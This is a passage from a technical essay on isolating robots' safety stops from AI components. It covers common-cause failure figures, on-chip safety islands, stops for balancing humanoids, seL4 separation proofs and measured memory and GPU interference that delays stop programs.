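Each measure earns all its points or none. A stop with two channels, or with one channel and automatic tests, needs at least 65 points. The simplified calculation then assumes that β is 2%. Hauke and colleagues call the scheme a compromise that is justified empirically but not scientifically.

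The 15 points for separated signal paths concern the distance between the stop's own channels, though a maker could easily mistake them for credit for separating the stop from the AI computer. According to Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines*, separate wiring or piping and sufficient clearances on circuit boards earn these points. A design can do without them, because two identical channels with no separation between their signal paths lose 35 points and still reach exactly the required 65 if they satisfy everything else.

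A worked example shows why β matters so much. Suppose that each channel fails dangerously at λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and that a test finds any failed channel once a year, so *T* = 8,760 hours. The rate at which the whole stop fails is roughly

βλ + (1 − β)²λ²*T*.

The second term covers independent failures. The two channels have a combined failure rate of 2λ. The first failure stays undetected for *T*/2 on average, and during that time the other channel fails at rate λ. Multiplying the three quantities gives λ²*T*, and the factor (1 − β)² removes the failures already counted as shared. ABB uses a formula of the same form for the probability of failure on demand, adding β times the worst channel's probability to the product of all the channels' probabilities.

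| β | Shared failures per hour | Independent failures per hour | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | better than the PL e range |
| 2% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | PL e |
| 10% | 10⁻⁷ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |
| 25% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |

At a β of 10%, the shared failures alone use up the whole allowance for PL e, and more frequent tests cannot bring the stop back to that level. Two channels in this example still fail about nine times less often than one, compared with 114 times less often if they were fully independent. Hauke and colleagues therefore overstate the loss a little for this case when they write that a β of 10% or more removes almost all the benefit of redundancy.

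Published figures may leave out common-cause failures. Microchip's safety model assumes independent channels with no common cause of failure, which corresponds to the 0% row. For one of its concept designs, Texas Instruments leaves the beta factor, circuit board layout and failure rates to whoever implements the design. A robot maker who buys such parts has to do the common-cause analysis for the finished robot, and should repeat it if the AI computer's power limit changes, because a hotter housing may raise the beta factor while the documented score stays the same.

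This analysis would not reveal a mistake in the safety side itself. Suppose an engineer set the scanner's protective field to 1.2 metres for an empty robot, which stops within 0.8 metres. With a full pallet, the robot needs 1.5 metres to stop and hits the person it has detected. Both channels have worked, the AI computer has not interfered, and the calculated failure rate is still correct because it covers only random failures. Physical separation keeps a new model from adding mistakes of this kind, but finding existing ones requires reviews and tests of the stop, such as braking trials with a full load.

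### A safety processor on the AI chip

As a compromise between using one computer and using two, chip makers put a small safety processor, often called a safety island, on the same chip as the AI accelerator. Texas Instruments gives the island on its Jacinto chips separate voltage, clock and reset domains and its own peripherals, so the island can keep working when the rest of the chip crashes.

NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)* describes a similar design, in which the island has its own clock crystal, voltage rail and internal memory. Hardware firewalls block unwanted access from the rest of the chip. The separation is weaker for external memory. According to NVIDIA's *FSI and Safety Services Package (FSISSP) Changes*, which covers the company's automotive platform, the island communicates with the main processors through a reserved area of shared DRAM, and some versions can also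 keep the island's code and data in DRAM. The island and the main processors also share the silicon, the package and the cooling.

NVIDIA advertises the island on IGX Thor, its current platform for industrial and medical machines, as "true hardware separation". That fairly describes the clock and the voltage rail. It fits the memory only if the stop runs entirely from the island's internal memory and needs nothing in the shared DRAM. Otherwise the stop also depends on firewalls and memory settings, which provide logical separation.

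Analog Devices lists causes that can affect two elements on one chip at once, including local heating, package stress, electromagnetic interference and latch-up (a short circuit inside the chip triggered by a disturbance). If such a cause changes both outputs in the same way, a circuit that compares them may not detect the change.

IEC 61508-2 deals with these problems in Annex E, which covers redundant channels on a single digital chip. IFA's *Safety microcontrollers growing in popularity* (2012) lists its main measures:

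- strict physical separation of the channels into blocks, with a minimum distance between them;
- protection against effects through the power supply, such as a dedicated supply for each block;
- self-tests in each channel that detect at least 60% of dangerous failures and respond to overheating caused by chip defects;
- symmetrical power lines, and interfaces that do not cross.

According to IFA, safety engineers rule out on-chip redundancy where the risk is particularly high. eeNews Europe's *Functional safety for integrated circuits* reports that Annex E accepts a β of up to 25% on a chip, and expresses doubt that a single chip can support a claim above SIL 3. In the worked example, a β of 25% led to PL d. To reach PL e, each channel would need a failure rate below about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

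The measures in Annex E are a useful checklist for a chip that places an AI accelerator beside a safety processor, because an accelerator under heavy load heats the chip and disturbs its power supply. The annex was not written for this arrangement, since the accelerator is not a redundant channel. A maker could ask the chip supplier to test the safety island while the accelerator runs at maximum power.

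NVIDIA calls the island on IGX Thor "SIL 3 capable" but gives SIL 2 as the target for the platform. Neither phrase means that a particular robot is certified, and NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* page refers builders to current third-party certificates for their configuration. The island may also be unavailable. In *Function Safety*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a reply states that the commercial modules of the older Jetson AGX Orin do not have functional safety elements enabled.

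IGX Thor also has an independent safety microcontroller on the circuit board that carries the AI module, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Safety MCU* documentation for the previous generation describes a microcontroller that is always on, monitors temperatures and voltages, and controls the AI module's power. A robot maker could have such an external chip open the contactors whenever the island stops sending a regular signal, so that a latch-up that disabled the entire AI chip would stop the robot. This would not help if the island kept sending the signal after its stop logic had failed.

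Learned vision is also moving onto robot makers' own controllers. Wessling (2026), in *Inbolt 3D vision runs on Universal Robots' Gen 7 controller*, reports that Inbolt's software, which locates a part and adjusts the robot arm's path on every cycle, no longer needs a separate industrial PC. Removing the PC removes a physical boundary, so the separation now depends on the controller's internal design. The arm may be as well separated as before if the safety functions have their own processors, memory and power supply inside the controller, and the vision software cannot affect any of them. A buyer should check both conditions.

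### Machines that fall when they lose power

Safe torque off works for the pallet robot because it stands still without power. A balancing humanoid would fall over, possibly onto the person who triggered the stop. If the robot is 1.7 metres tall, anyone within about that distance is in danger, even if its feet stop at once.

Agility Robotics' latest humanoid stops differently. It drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. This resembles a category 1 stop, in which the machine moves under control and then loses power. But if the control fails halfway, cutting the power does not help, because the robot is not yet stable.

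The safe-stop function of such a robot therefore includes its balance sensors, joint motors and control software, as well as enough battery charge to finish kneeling. If the control software calculates a new movement every 20 milliseconds and kneeling takes 1.5 seconds, it must complete 75 calculations in a row on time, whereas the pallet robot's stop needs none. Sharing a battery with the AI computer is also a more serious problem, since a model that drains the battery could leave the robot unable to kneel.

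Redundancy is also harder for a robot that has to balance. The pallet robot can safely stop whenever either of its two channels signals a stop. When two balance controllers give conflicting commands about which way to lean, neither command is safe by default. The designers need a third controller to outvote a faulty one, or some other way to identify the correct command.

If the kneeling function has its own computer and sensors, a partition can still protect it from a speech or vision model, but not from updates to a learned balance controller, which is part of the stop. The same would apply to Digit, Agility's warehouse humanoid, if a learned model detected people and triggered its stop. According to Futurum's *How NVIDIA is Building a Critical Safety Layer for Physical AI*, Agility is integrating IGX Thor into Digit's system for detecting people.

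Standards for these robots are at an early stage. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reports on a new international standard for testing how well legged robots perform on stairs, slopes and obstacles.

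China has published its first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. According to the Beijing Daily (北京日报) article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. They also require robots to update their own state at least 200 times per second and to calculate whole-body movements within 20 milliseconds, during which a robot at the recommended top speed moves one centimetre. These figures describe how well a working robot must perform, so a designer still has to use a risk assessment to set a target for how rarely the kneeling function may fail.

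### The cost of a second computer

A second computer adds parts, wiring and weight to every robot, and often a second set of sensors. Universal Robots says that running Inbolt's software on its controller saves hardware and integration work. Carmakers are also replacing many small control units with central computers (Andreasyan, Struve et al., 2026, *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*).

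Andreasyan and colleagues also argue that engineering work, including renewed certification after remote updates, costs more than hardware in vehicle safety. They have not calibrated their cost model with industrial data, but a simple calculation shows when their argument would favour a second computer. Suppose separate hardware adds €200 per robot and saves €20,000 of renewed analysis per release. For 1,000 robots, the hardware costs €200,000, which would be recovered after ten monthly releases. For 100,000 robots, it costs €20 million, which would take 1,000 monthly releases, or more than 80 years, to recover. Mass production therefore favours shared hardware, as Malm and colleagues noted.

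The objection about sensors is weaker because one scanner can serve both purposes if its stop signal goes straight to the safety controller and the AI computer receives only a copy of the distance data. The pallet robot would need its cameras for navigation anyway. Extra weight hardly matters on a machine that carries 1,200 kg, but on a humanoid every extra kilogram shortens battery life and makes a fall more dangerous. Even so, a humanoid needs only a second computer just powerful enough to lower it to a kneeling position, not a duplicate of the AI computer.

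## Proofs of logical separation on a shared computer

When the stop and the AI components share one computer, software has to provide the separation that wires and housings provided before. Suppose a cheaper version of the example robot has no separate safety controller. A small stop program reads the scanner and controls the contactors. The same computer also runs Linux, which hosts the vision and speech models and the drivers for the cameras, network and graphics processor (GPU). The maker has to show that nothing on the Linux side can change the stop program's data or make the program miss its deadline. Mathematical proofs can support part of this claim.

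### Dividing one computer

A processor has at least two modes. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in a privileged mode and can change every hardware setting, while ordinary programs run in user mode and cannot. A separation kernel's main task is to keep programs in separate compartments. A hypervisor gives each operating system its own virtual machine. One kernel can do both jobs. In avionics, "partition" means the compartment itself rather than the boundary around it.

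The kernel divides memory using the memory management unit (MMU), which checks every address a program tries to read or write. The kernel keeps a table of permitted addresses for each compartment and loads that table whenever it switches to the compartment.

The MMU checks only the processor's memory accesses. GPUs, cameras and network adapters often use direct memory access (DMA), reading and writing memory without involving the processor. An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) checks these accesses against a separate table for each device.

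The kernel divides time with a timer that interrupts whatever program is running. With fixed time slots, it follows a timetable that engineers set in advance. For example, in every 10-millisecond cycle, the stop program might get the first 2 milliseconds and the Linux side the other 8. If someone steps into the protective field just after the stop program has read the scanner, the next reading comes 10 milliseconds later and the decision at most 2 milliseconds after that. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 1.8 centimetres in those 12 milliseconds.

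### A faulty write and a runaway loop

Suppose an update installs a buggy camera driver. The driver tries to write to the address where the stop program stores the latest scanner distance, 0.9 metres.

1. The driver executes an instruction to write 9.0 to that address.
2. The MMU finds no permission for the address in the Linux side's table.
3. The MMU blocks the write and the processor switches to the kernel.
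4. The kernel halts or restarts the faulty software. The stored distance is still 0.9 metres.

The same bug might also make the driver tell the camera hardware to place its next image at that address. This write bypasses the MMU, so only the IOMMU can block it. Rushby (1999) warned of such writes in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a report for NASA and the US aviation authority, and suggested restricting the addresses that a device can generate, for instance by hard-wiring some of its address lines. According to Rushby, a stray write led to the loss of the Phobos I spacecraft when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

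Suppose the speech model's runtime gets stuck in an endless loop. The loop doesn't break any memory rules, so neither the MMU nor the IOMMU reacts. It runs until the Linux side's time slot ends, when the timer interrupts it. The kernel then saves the loop's registers and loads those of the stop program, which reads the scanner on schedule. The loop resumes in the Linux side's next slot, so the robot can no longer process speech, but it still stops for people.

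The timer does not solve every such problem. If the loop is in the kernel, there may be nothing left to take control. Rushby describes how design faults on the Magellan spacecraft led to a loop that did nothing except reset the watchdog timer meant to detect it. A program may also still hold a shared device, such as the scanner's network port, when its slot ends, and taking away its processor time does not free the device. Rushby therefore recommends that a trusted manager program own each shared device.

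Giving the stop program its own time slot suspends other programs on the main processor, but a GPU that has already received a long calculation may keep running during that slot and compete with the stop program for memory.

### Rushby's criterion and its use in aircraft

Aircraft makers faced the choice between separate and shared computers decades ago. Traditionally, the autopilot, the flight management system and other functions each had their own computer, so faults rarely spread. Newer designs put several functions on one computer to reduce weight, power use and maintenance. For these designs, Rushby proposed the "Gold Standard for Partitioning", a benchmark under which a shared system should contain faults as effectively as an ideal system where each compartment has its own processor and devices and communicates with the others only over dedicated lines.

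The benchmark is hard to test because the ideal system does not exist. Rushby therefore offered an alternative criterion, that software in one compartment must not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another. If this holds, an engineer can develop and test a function on the real computer while the other compartments are empty or contain simple stand-ins, and the results will remain valid when those compartments contain real, possibly faulty software.

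The robot's maker wants to use the same argument for the stop program and the vision model. Without logical separation, Rushby notes, all software that shares the computer needs the same assurance as the most critical function, much as IEC 61508 requires. The criterion does not cover hardware failures, such as a defective processor that stops both programs. Rushby leaves that problem to duplicate hardware.

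The aviation industry's standard interface for such computers is ARINC 653. The system integrator writes tables that give each compartment its memory, its time slots in a repeating cycle and its message ports. If a supplier changes one function within those limits, the other functions keep their memory and time slots, and the evidence for them remains valid. The integrator still has to check the changed function, its messages and any changes to the tables.

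A system can conform to ARINC 653 without reliably keeping its programs separate. Rapita Systems, a company that sells timing analysis tools, quotes the standard's warning that compliance must not be taken to assure robust partitioning. The standard defines the services an operating system provides to programs, and a flawed kernel could provide all of them. Certification methods for shared computers also took time to develop. Rushby (2001) noted in *Modular Certification* that authorities certified airplanes as a whole and had no established basis for certifying software components separately. DO-297, guidance published in 2005, set out how they could accept a shared computer and its applications in stages.

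### Noninterference

To prove that one side leaves the other unaffected, engineers need an exact definition. Computer security researchers supplied one, which they call noninterference.

Treat the computer as a machine that moves from one state to the next, where a state is the complete contents of its memory and registers. Every step is an action by either the stop program, *S*, or the learned side, *L*. For a sequence of actions α, let

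- run(α) be the state that the computer reaches from its starting state;
- purge(α) be the same sequence with all of *L*'s actions deleted;
- view(*s*) be the part of state *s* that *S* can observe.

*L* does not interfere with *S* if, for every possible sequence α,

view(run(α)) = view(run(purge(α))).

In other words, *S* observes exactly what it would have if *L* had done nothing. Suppose that α consists of "read scanner", "find people" and "compare distance", and that *L* performs only "find people". If that action overwrites the stored distance of 0.9 metres with 9.0 metres, *S* observes 9.0 instead of 0.9 and the condition fails.

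Nobody can test every sequence, but it is enough to prove two facts about single steps:

1. No action by *L* changes *S*'s view.
2. If two states look the same to *S*, they still look the same after *S* performs the same action in both.

The proof compares a run of the full sequence with a run of the purged sequence. The two runs start with equal views. *L*'s actions occur only in the full run and, by fact 1, leave the view unchanged. *S*'s actions occur in both runs and, by fact 2, keep the views equal. The views therefore match at the end, however long the sequence is.

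Fact 1 has to hold for every action that the hardware and kernel allow *L* to take, so the proof does not depend on the model and can cover one that nobody has trained yet. No amount of testing with the current model could establish that Fact 1 will hold for a future one.

DiVito (1998) used methods from computer security to build a formal model of partitioning for aircraft computers, wrote it in the language of a proof tool and applied it to three candidate designs. The designs were simplified versions of features in real systems, so a programmer could still introduce errors when turning one into code.

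The definition has two gaps when applied to the robot. First, the AI computer may send a request to mute the protective fields, which is an action by *L* that is supposed to change *S*'s view. Engineers have to weaken the condition to let *L* change only an agreed mailbox. The proof then shows that *L* affects *S* only through the mailbox, but the requests that arrive there may still be dangerous. Second, the equation does not include time. If a busy GPU makes the stop program reach the right decision 50 milliseconds late, the two views may still be equal. To rule this out, the definition would have to include the time of each output.

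### The seL4 proofs

The best-known proofs of this kind concern seL4, a very small kernel that can also serve as a hypervisor. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists these properties, which computers have checked line by line:

| Property | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes |
| Binary correctness | The compiled machine code matches the C code |
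| Integrity | A program cannot change data without permission |
| Availability | A program cannot interfere with others' access to resources |
| Confidentiality | A program cannot learn others' data without permission |
| Initialization | The system starts with the access rights that its designers specified |

Confidentiality matters for a safe stop because it is the property closest to noninterference. If no information about what the vision model does can reach the stop program, the model cannot have affected anything the stop program observes. Confidentiality holds only between groups of programs that take turns under one of seL4's schedulers, so the maker would have to use that scheduler.

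Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the first proof of functional correctness took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser adds that the effort of proof grows with the square of the specification's size, which makes a proof of this kind unrealistic for Linux, with its tens of millions of lines.

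The foundation reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009. It is not a neutral source, but it also reports defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, and this contrast is good evidence that the proofs work. It also means that the assumptions deserve most of an assessor's attention. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* includes the following:

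- about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors are correct;
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state;
- the hardware works as the formal model predicts;
- the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly;
- devices that use DMA are absent or do not misbehave.

Some of these assumptions have turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a cache maintenance flaw in all earlier versions that could crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors, even in verified configurations. A program needed unusual access rights to trigger it, which the foundation's standard frameworks for building systems do not grant. On the robot, such a crash would halt the stop program, perhaps while its output was still holding the contactors closed. An external watchdog, like the one suggested for safety islands, would stop the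 robot if this happened.

### Several cores and exact timing

The proofs apply to a processor with one active core. With two, the vision model and the stop program can run at the same time, and two programs can call the kernel at once. The developers plan to solve this with a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4 in its own memory. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the multikernel proofs for the third quarter of 2028. Multicore versions without proofs are already available. *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a crash in the version that combines several cores with virtual machines, a combination an AI computer would probably use.

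Timing needs separate evidence. A timer interrupt may have to wait while the kernel finishes a task, so the robot's designers need an upper limit on how long the kernel can take. Researchers calculated such limits for older Arm processors, but Heiser reports that the analysis became outdated after Arm stopped publishing how long each instruction takes. The researchers recently repeated the analysis for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors.

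A newer version of the kernel, designed for mixed-criticality systems, can limit each program's share of processor time. In Heiser's example, a network driver is allowed only 2 of every 10 microseconds, which leaves 80% for a critical control loop. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the company Proofcraft has proved this version functionally correct on RISC-V and is adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm.

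None of this removes delays from shared caches. Sison (2026) points out in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* that merely accessing memory changes the state of the hardware that programs share. If the vision model fills the cache with image data, the stop program has to fetch its data from slower memory when its turn comes. Kernel developers are working on "time protection", which is meant to remove such effects. In *Where are we with time protection* (September 2026), Sison described the verification as still under way.

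### From the theorem to the robot

Kry10, a company that sells an operating system based on seL4, has written a safety manual for almost the same design. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes the manual's example, a system that runs a machine and stops it when a person is too close. According to the manual, builders should protect the safety function against memory corruption, process corruption, faulty inputs and faulty outputs. The kernel's isolation helps protect against corruption, but builders must handle most faulty inputs themselves.

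If the scanner's readings arrive through a network driver on the Linux side, that driver can delay or alter them without touching the stop program's memory. The stop program therefore needs its own port and driver, or a way to detect changed and late messages. A separate driver can be quite small. Heiser cites an Ethernet driver with 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same hardware.

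Separation is harder to prove for the GPU. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* includes one for the Jetson TX2, an older NVIDIA module with a GPU and six processor cores, but the proof covers only one of those cores. None of the listed configurations covers the IOMMU, the mechanism that would stop stray writes from the GPU, so the proof assumes that the GPU never writes where it shouldn't.

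In principle, the maker could prove the GPU driver correct instead. Researchers have done this for a simple DMA device, but GPU drivers are far larger. By Heiser's rule, a specification 50 times as large would need 2,500 times the effort, and the work would start again with each new driver. AI tools are reducing the effort proofs take, but GPUs also contain small processors that run their own firmware, and faulty firmware could start a stray write even if the driver were correct.

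A better approach is to run Linux and the GPU driver in a virtual machine and use the IOMMU to confine the GPU to the virtual machine's memory. This covers both driver and firmware faults, and Heiser recommends it for reusing Linux drivers. The evidence for the IOMMU then has to come from reviews and tests, such as deliberately programming each device to write outside its assigned memory. Ready-made support is limited. In September 2025, *TS R&D Update* (Heiser, 2025) listed a virtual machine for two-dimensional graphics, which is not enough to run a neural network.

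### Updates and the assumptions

Whether the theorem still applies after an update depends on what the update changes.

| Change | What the maker has to establish again |
|---|---|
| Model parameters or runtime | Nothing about memory separation, if access rights stay the same |
| GPU driver or firmware | That the IOMMU still confines the GPU and Linux cannot change its tables |
| Memory map or time slots | That the new settings still separate the two sides |
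| Kernel version, settings or board | That the proofs cover the new combination |

A mistake in the memory map can break the separation even when the kernel works as proven. Suppose a larger vision model needs 6 gigabytes instead of 4, and the engineer who enlarges its memory area accidentally includes the page with the scanner readings. The kernel then correctly allows the vision model to overwrite them. The kernel's proof remains valid, because the integrity theorem applies only if the designers give isolated programs no write access to each other's memory. On some platforms, a verified start-up program can set the access rights exactly as a configuration file describes, but it would reproduce any mistake in that file. The maker therefore has to check the configuration file.

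In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), Gerwin Klein of Proofcraft explains that even simple hardware changes used to require a proof expert, because the seL4 proofs depended on constants such as device addresses. Proofcraft has since made the proofs more general, which raised the share of supported Arm platforms with verified configurations from 13% to 90% within a year.

After an audit of code outside the proofs, in which Anthropic reported a number of issues, the foundation released kernel version 17.0.0 and recommended that users upgrade. A maker who keeps the old kernel may leave known flaws in software that the stop program depends on. But upgrading changes that software, so the maker has to repeat part of the safety analysis that the partition was supposed to make unnecessary.

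## Measurements of interference on shared hardware

A memory management unit controls which addresses a program may use, but not how long each access takes. On the cheaper version of the example robot, where the stop program and the AI components share a computer, a new vision model can make the stop program late without breaking any access rule. Engineers mostly measure this delay by running the model and the stop program together and timing the stop.

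### What memory protection leaves shared

Caches are small, fast memories close to the processor cores. The cores usually share the largest one, so the vision model can push the stop program's data out of it. A private cache for each core doesn't always prevent this. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues, 2026) models the Raspberry Pi 4, a small four-core computer. On this computer, everything in a core's private cache must also be in the shared one, so other cores can push data out of both.

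Memory bandwidth, the amount of data main memory can deliver per second, is often the tightest limit. A language model rereads most of its parameters for every token, or word fragment, it produces. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) puts this at 15.2 GB per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, while typical robot tasks on the processor move at most 1.6 GB per run. A GPU also issues thousands of memory requests at once, which crowd out the few from the processor. All these requests travel over the interconnect, the wiring inside the chip, where they can queue before reaching memory.

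The GPU has its own queue. *Characterizing Mobile SoC for Accelerating Heterogeneous LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which a phone game's frame rate fell to zero while a language model processed a prompt on the GPU. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) reports that launching GPU calculations and resuming processor threads took longer as the number of processes grew. A queue on the GPU delays the stop only if the stop needs the GPU, as it would if it relied on a camera-based person detector running there.

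Finally, a chip lowers its clock speed when it gets too hot or draws too much power. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) ran two neural networks at once on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots. As the module approached its 20-watt limit, the GPU clock dropped to about half its maximum. If the CPU clock also halved, the stop program would take about twice as long, even if it never accessed main memory.

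### How much slower tasks become

The usual experiment measures how long a task takes alone and then beside a competing program. Cinque, De Simone and Ottaviano (2024), in *Temporal isolation assessment in virtualized safety-critical mixed-criticality systems*, tested an automatic train control system on the Xen hypervisor. Maximum execution times rose severely under stress, even with each virtual processor tied to a physical core, as designers of such systems prefer.

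More recent experiments cover the kinds of computers that robots use. *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues, 2026) studies competition between processor cores on four machines. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) tests the same image classifier on the processor and the GPU of one module.

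| Computer | Task | Competing load | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4 | Matrix multiplication with a 30 ms deadline | A program writing to memory | Missed deadlines rise from none to about 50% | Khelassi and colleagues |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | Reading a large array | Three cores writing to memory | Up to 88 times slower | Sullivan and colleagues |
| DGX Spark, shared memory | Obstacle mapping and three other tasks | Language model on the GPU | 1.7 to 2.5 times slower | Zhang and Ma |
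| H200 server, separate GPU memory | The same tasks | Language model on the GPU | No slowdown | Zhang and Ma |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | Image classification on the processor | Processor, memory, disk and Bluetooth load | From 14.5 to 104 ms | Swami |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | Image classification on the GPU | The same load | Steady at 10.6 ms | Swami |

The comparison between the DGX Spark and the H200 server is the most useful for choosing between physical and logical separation. The two machines differ in many ways, but Zhang and Ma also traced the delay to its source. On the DGX Spark, GPU traffic raised the average memory access time from 126 to 284 nanoseconds but barely changed the share of accesses that missed the cache. The delay therefore arose in the main memory that the processor and GPU share. A separate safety controller avoids this delay, as does a safety island that runs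 entirely from internal memory.

The factor of 88 arises because memory chips consist of banks that operate in parallel, but requests to the same bank have to wait for one another. The slowdown was greatest when all the competing writes went to a single bank, even though they amounted to less than 440 MB per second, under 3% of the memory's peak bandwidth. Traffic spread over all the banks used more bandwidth but caused less slowdown.

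Ordinary testing can easily miss such delays. In Swami's experiment, the classifier's answers stayed the same under load, so it would have passed an accuracy test. Averages can also mislead, because with the processor only 25% loaded, the mean time rose from 14.5 to 33 ms, but the slowest 1% of runs took over 111 ms. The load competed for processor time as well as memory, so memory contention explains only part of the increase. It may also explain only part of the Raspberry Pi 4 result, because Khelassi and colleagues describe the two programs as running on different cores in one passage and on the same core in another.

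### From milliseconds to distance

Suppose the stop program has its own core and reads the scanner every 10 ms. It must decide within 10 ms of each reading and needs 3 ms when it runs alone. The current vision model doubles this to 6 ms, which leaves 4 ms to spare. After an update, a larger model makes the program take four times as long as it does alone, or 12 ms. The decision is now 2 ms late, and at 1.5 metres per second the robot travels 3 mm further.

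Three millimetres hardly matter, but the real effect depends on what happens to a late decision:

- If the program is still busy when the next reading is due and skips it, it reads the scanner only every 20 ms. Someone who steps into the field just after a reading waits up to 20 ms for the next one and another 12 ms for the decision. The design allowed 20 ms in total, so the robot travels up to 1.8 cm too far.
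- If the operating system ends every calculation at its deadline, no decision is ever completed while the new model is busy, and the robot does not stop.
- If an external watchdog opens the contactors whenever a decision fails to arrive within 10 ms, the robot stops on time. It will also stop when nobody is there, and customers will complain, but nobody gets hurt.

With an 88-fold slowdown, the decision would take 264 ms and the robot would travel 38 cm further. That would use up almost all the margin of a robot that needs 0.8 metres to stop and has a 1.2-metre protective field.

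A stop program should slow down much less than the task that slowed down 88 times, because that task does little except read from memory. If a program normally spends a fraction *m* of its time waiting for memory, and those waits become *s* times longer, its total time grows by a factor of 1 − *m* + *ms*. For *m* = 0.1 and *s* = 88, the factor is 9.7, so the decision takes 29 ms and the machine travels an extra 2.9 cm. A small stop program that rarely needs data from outside its cache is therefore much safer, provided other programs cannot push its data out of the cache.

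### Limits on memory, cache and GPU use

Bandwidth limits are the most direct remedy for interference. *Revisiting MemGuard Overhead* (2026) explains MemGuard, the method that most later work builds on. MemGuard counts each core's memory accesses, pauses a core that has used up its budget, and restores the budgets at regular intervals. The timer that restores them adds some execution time. In *A Centralized Performance Monitoring Architecture for Heterogeneous Multicore SoCs* (2026), similar limits reduced the largest variation in the execution time of vision programs from 138.9% to 20.7%.

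Pausing the competing task altogether is simpler. On the Raspberry Pi 4, Khelassi and colleagues used a monitoring program that froze the competing task whenever it took too much processor time, and all 100 runs met their deadline. But the program checked only every 50 ms, so a task with a 30 ms deadline could start and miss it between two checks. The result is encouraging for regular loads but is no guarantee for irregular ones.

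Cache partitioning reserves part of the shared cache for each program, which stops other programs from evicting a small stop program's data. It does not divide the bandwidth behind the cache, where the delay on the DGX Spark arose, so designers need to consider both cache and bandwidth. *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2025) defines a task's slowdown as *C*(*b*, *k*)/*C*(*B*, *K*), where *C* is the worst-case execution time, *b* and *k* are the task's shares of bandwidth and cache, and *B* and *K* are the full amounts.

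GPU partitioning matters when a safety-related task needs the GPU. In *VUDA* (2026), a perception network on a Jetson AGX Orin had to finish within 33.33 ms while the GPU also drew graphics. When the two took turns, the network missed its deadline 80.1% of the time, and the best settings reduced this only to 61.6%. When each had its own group of GPU cores, all 1,861 runs met the deadline, the slowest by 1.72 ms. By the same reasoning as for failure-free test hours, this shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate under that graphics load is below about 0.16%. With other graphics loads, some runs missed the deadline despite the partition.

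Martín and colleagues compared NVIDIA's methods for isolating programs that share a GPU. Green Contexts, which assign GPU cores to a program but do not divide memory, isolated two networks poorly on the Orin Nano, where the power limit cut the clock speed. On the larger AGX Orin, with more power available and the clock fixed, isolation was nearly ideal. Multi-Instance GPU, which also divides memory, gave the strongest isolation on a data-centre GPU, though larger models still missed some deadlines at high load.

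Partitioning the GPU does little to protect a stop program on the processor from interference. Zhang and Ma cut the language model from 48 GPU cores to 8, but this helped the processor's tasks very little. Pausing the GPU whenever such a task ran also failed, with up to 84.8% of deadlines missed, because the GPU stopped only after finishing its current pass through the model, which takes about 70 ms for a language model. Their scheduler, Ripple, breaks each pass into smaller pieces and runs a piece only if the waiting tasks have enough time left. This kept missed deadlines within the 2% target.

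A rate of 2% may be acceptable for navigation, but not for a safe stop. If someone enters the protective field once an hour and 2% of stops are dangerously late, the stop fails 0.02 times per hour, which is 200 times the upper limit for PL a. Ripple also relies on changes to the software that runs the model. The robot's maker updates this software, so a faulty release could disable the protection. A limit that protects the stop should therefore be outside the learned component's control.

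### Measured worst cases and enforced budgets

If the old vision model never causes more than a twofold slowdown in a month of runs, that is good evidence about that model only. The next model may read memory in a different order or use larger blocks, and its worst-case slowdown may be fourfold.

Predicting the change from a simple measure such as bandwidth is risky, since the traffic that slowed the Raspberry Pi 5 most used the least bandwidth. *PairSight* (2026) reports a similar difficulty for neural networks that share a GPU. Calculations limited by memory slowed markedly beside both memory-limited and arithmetic-limited ones, although a common rule of thumb holds that they should run well beside the latter.

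Stress programs are a better test than the old model because engineers can make them interfere more than any model they expect to release. However, the engineers must know what to stress, because the heaviest traffic did not cause the most interference on any of Sullivan and colleagues' four machines.

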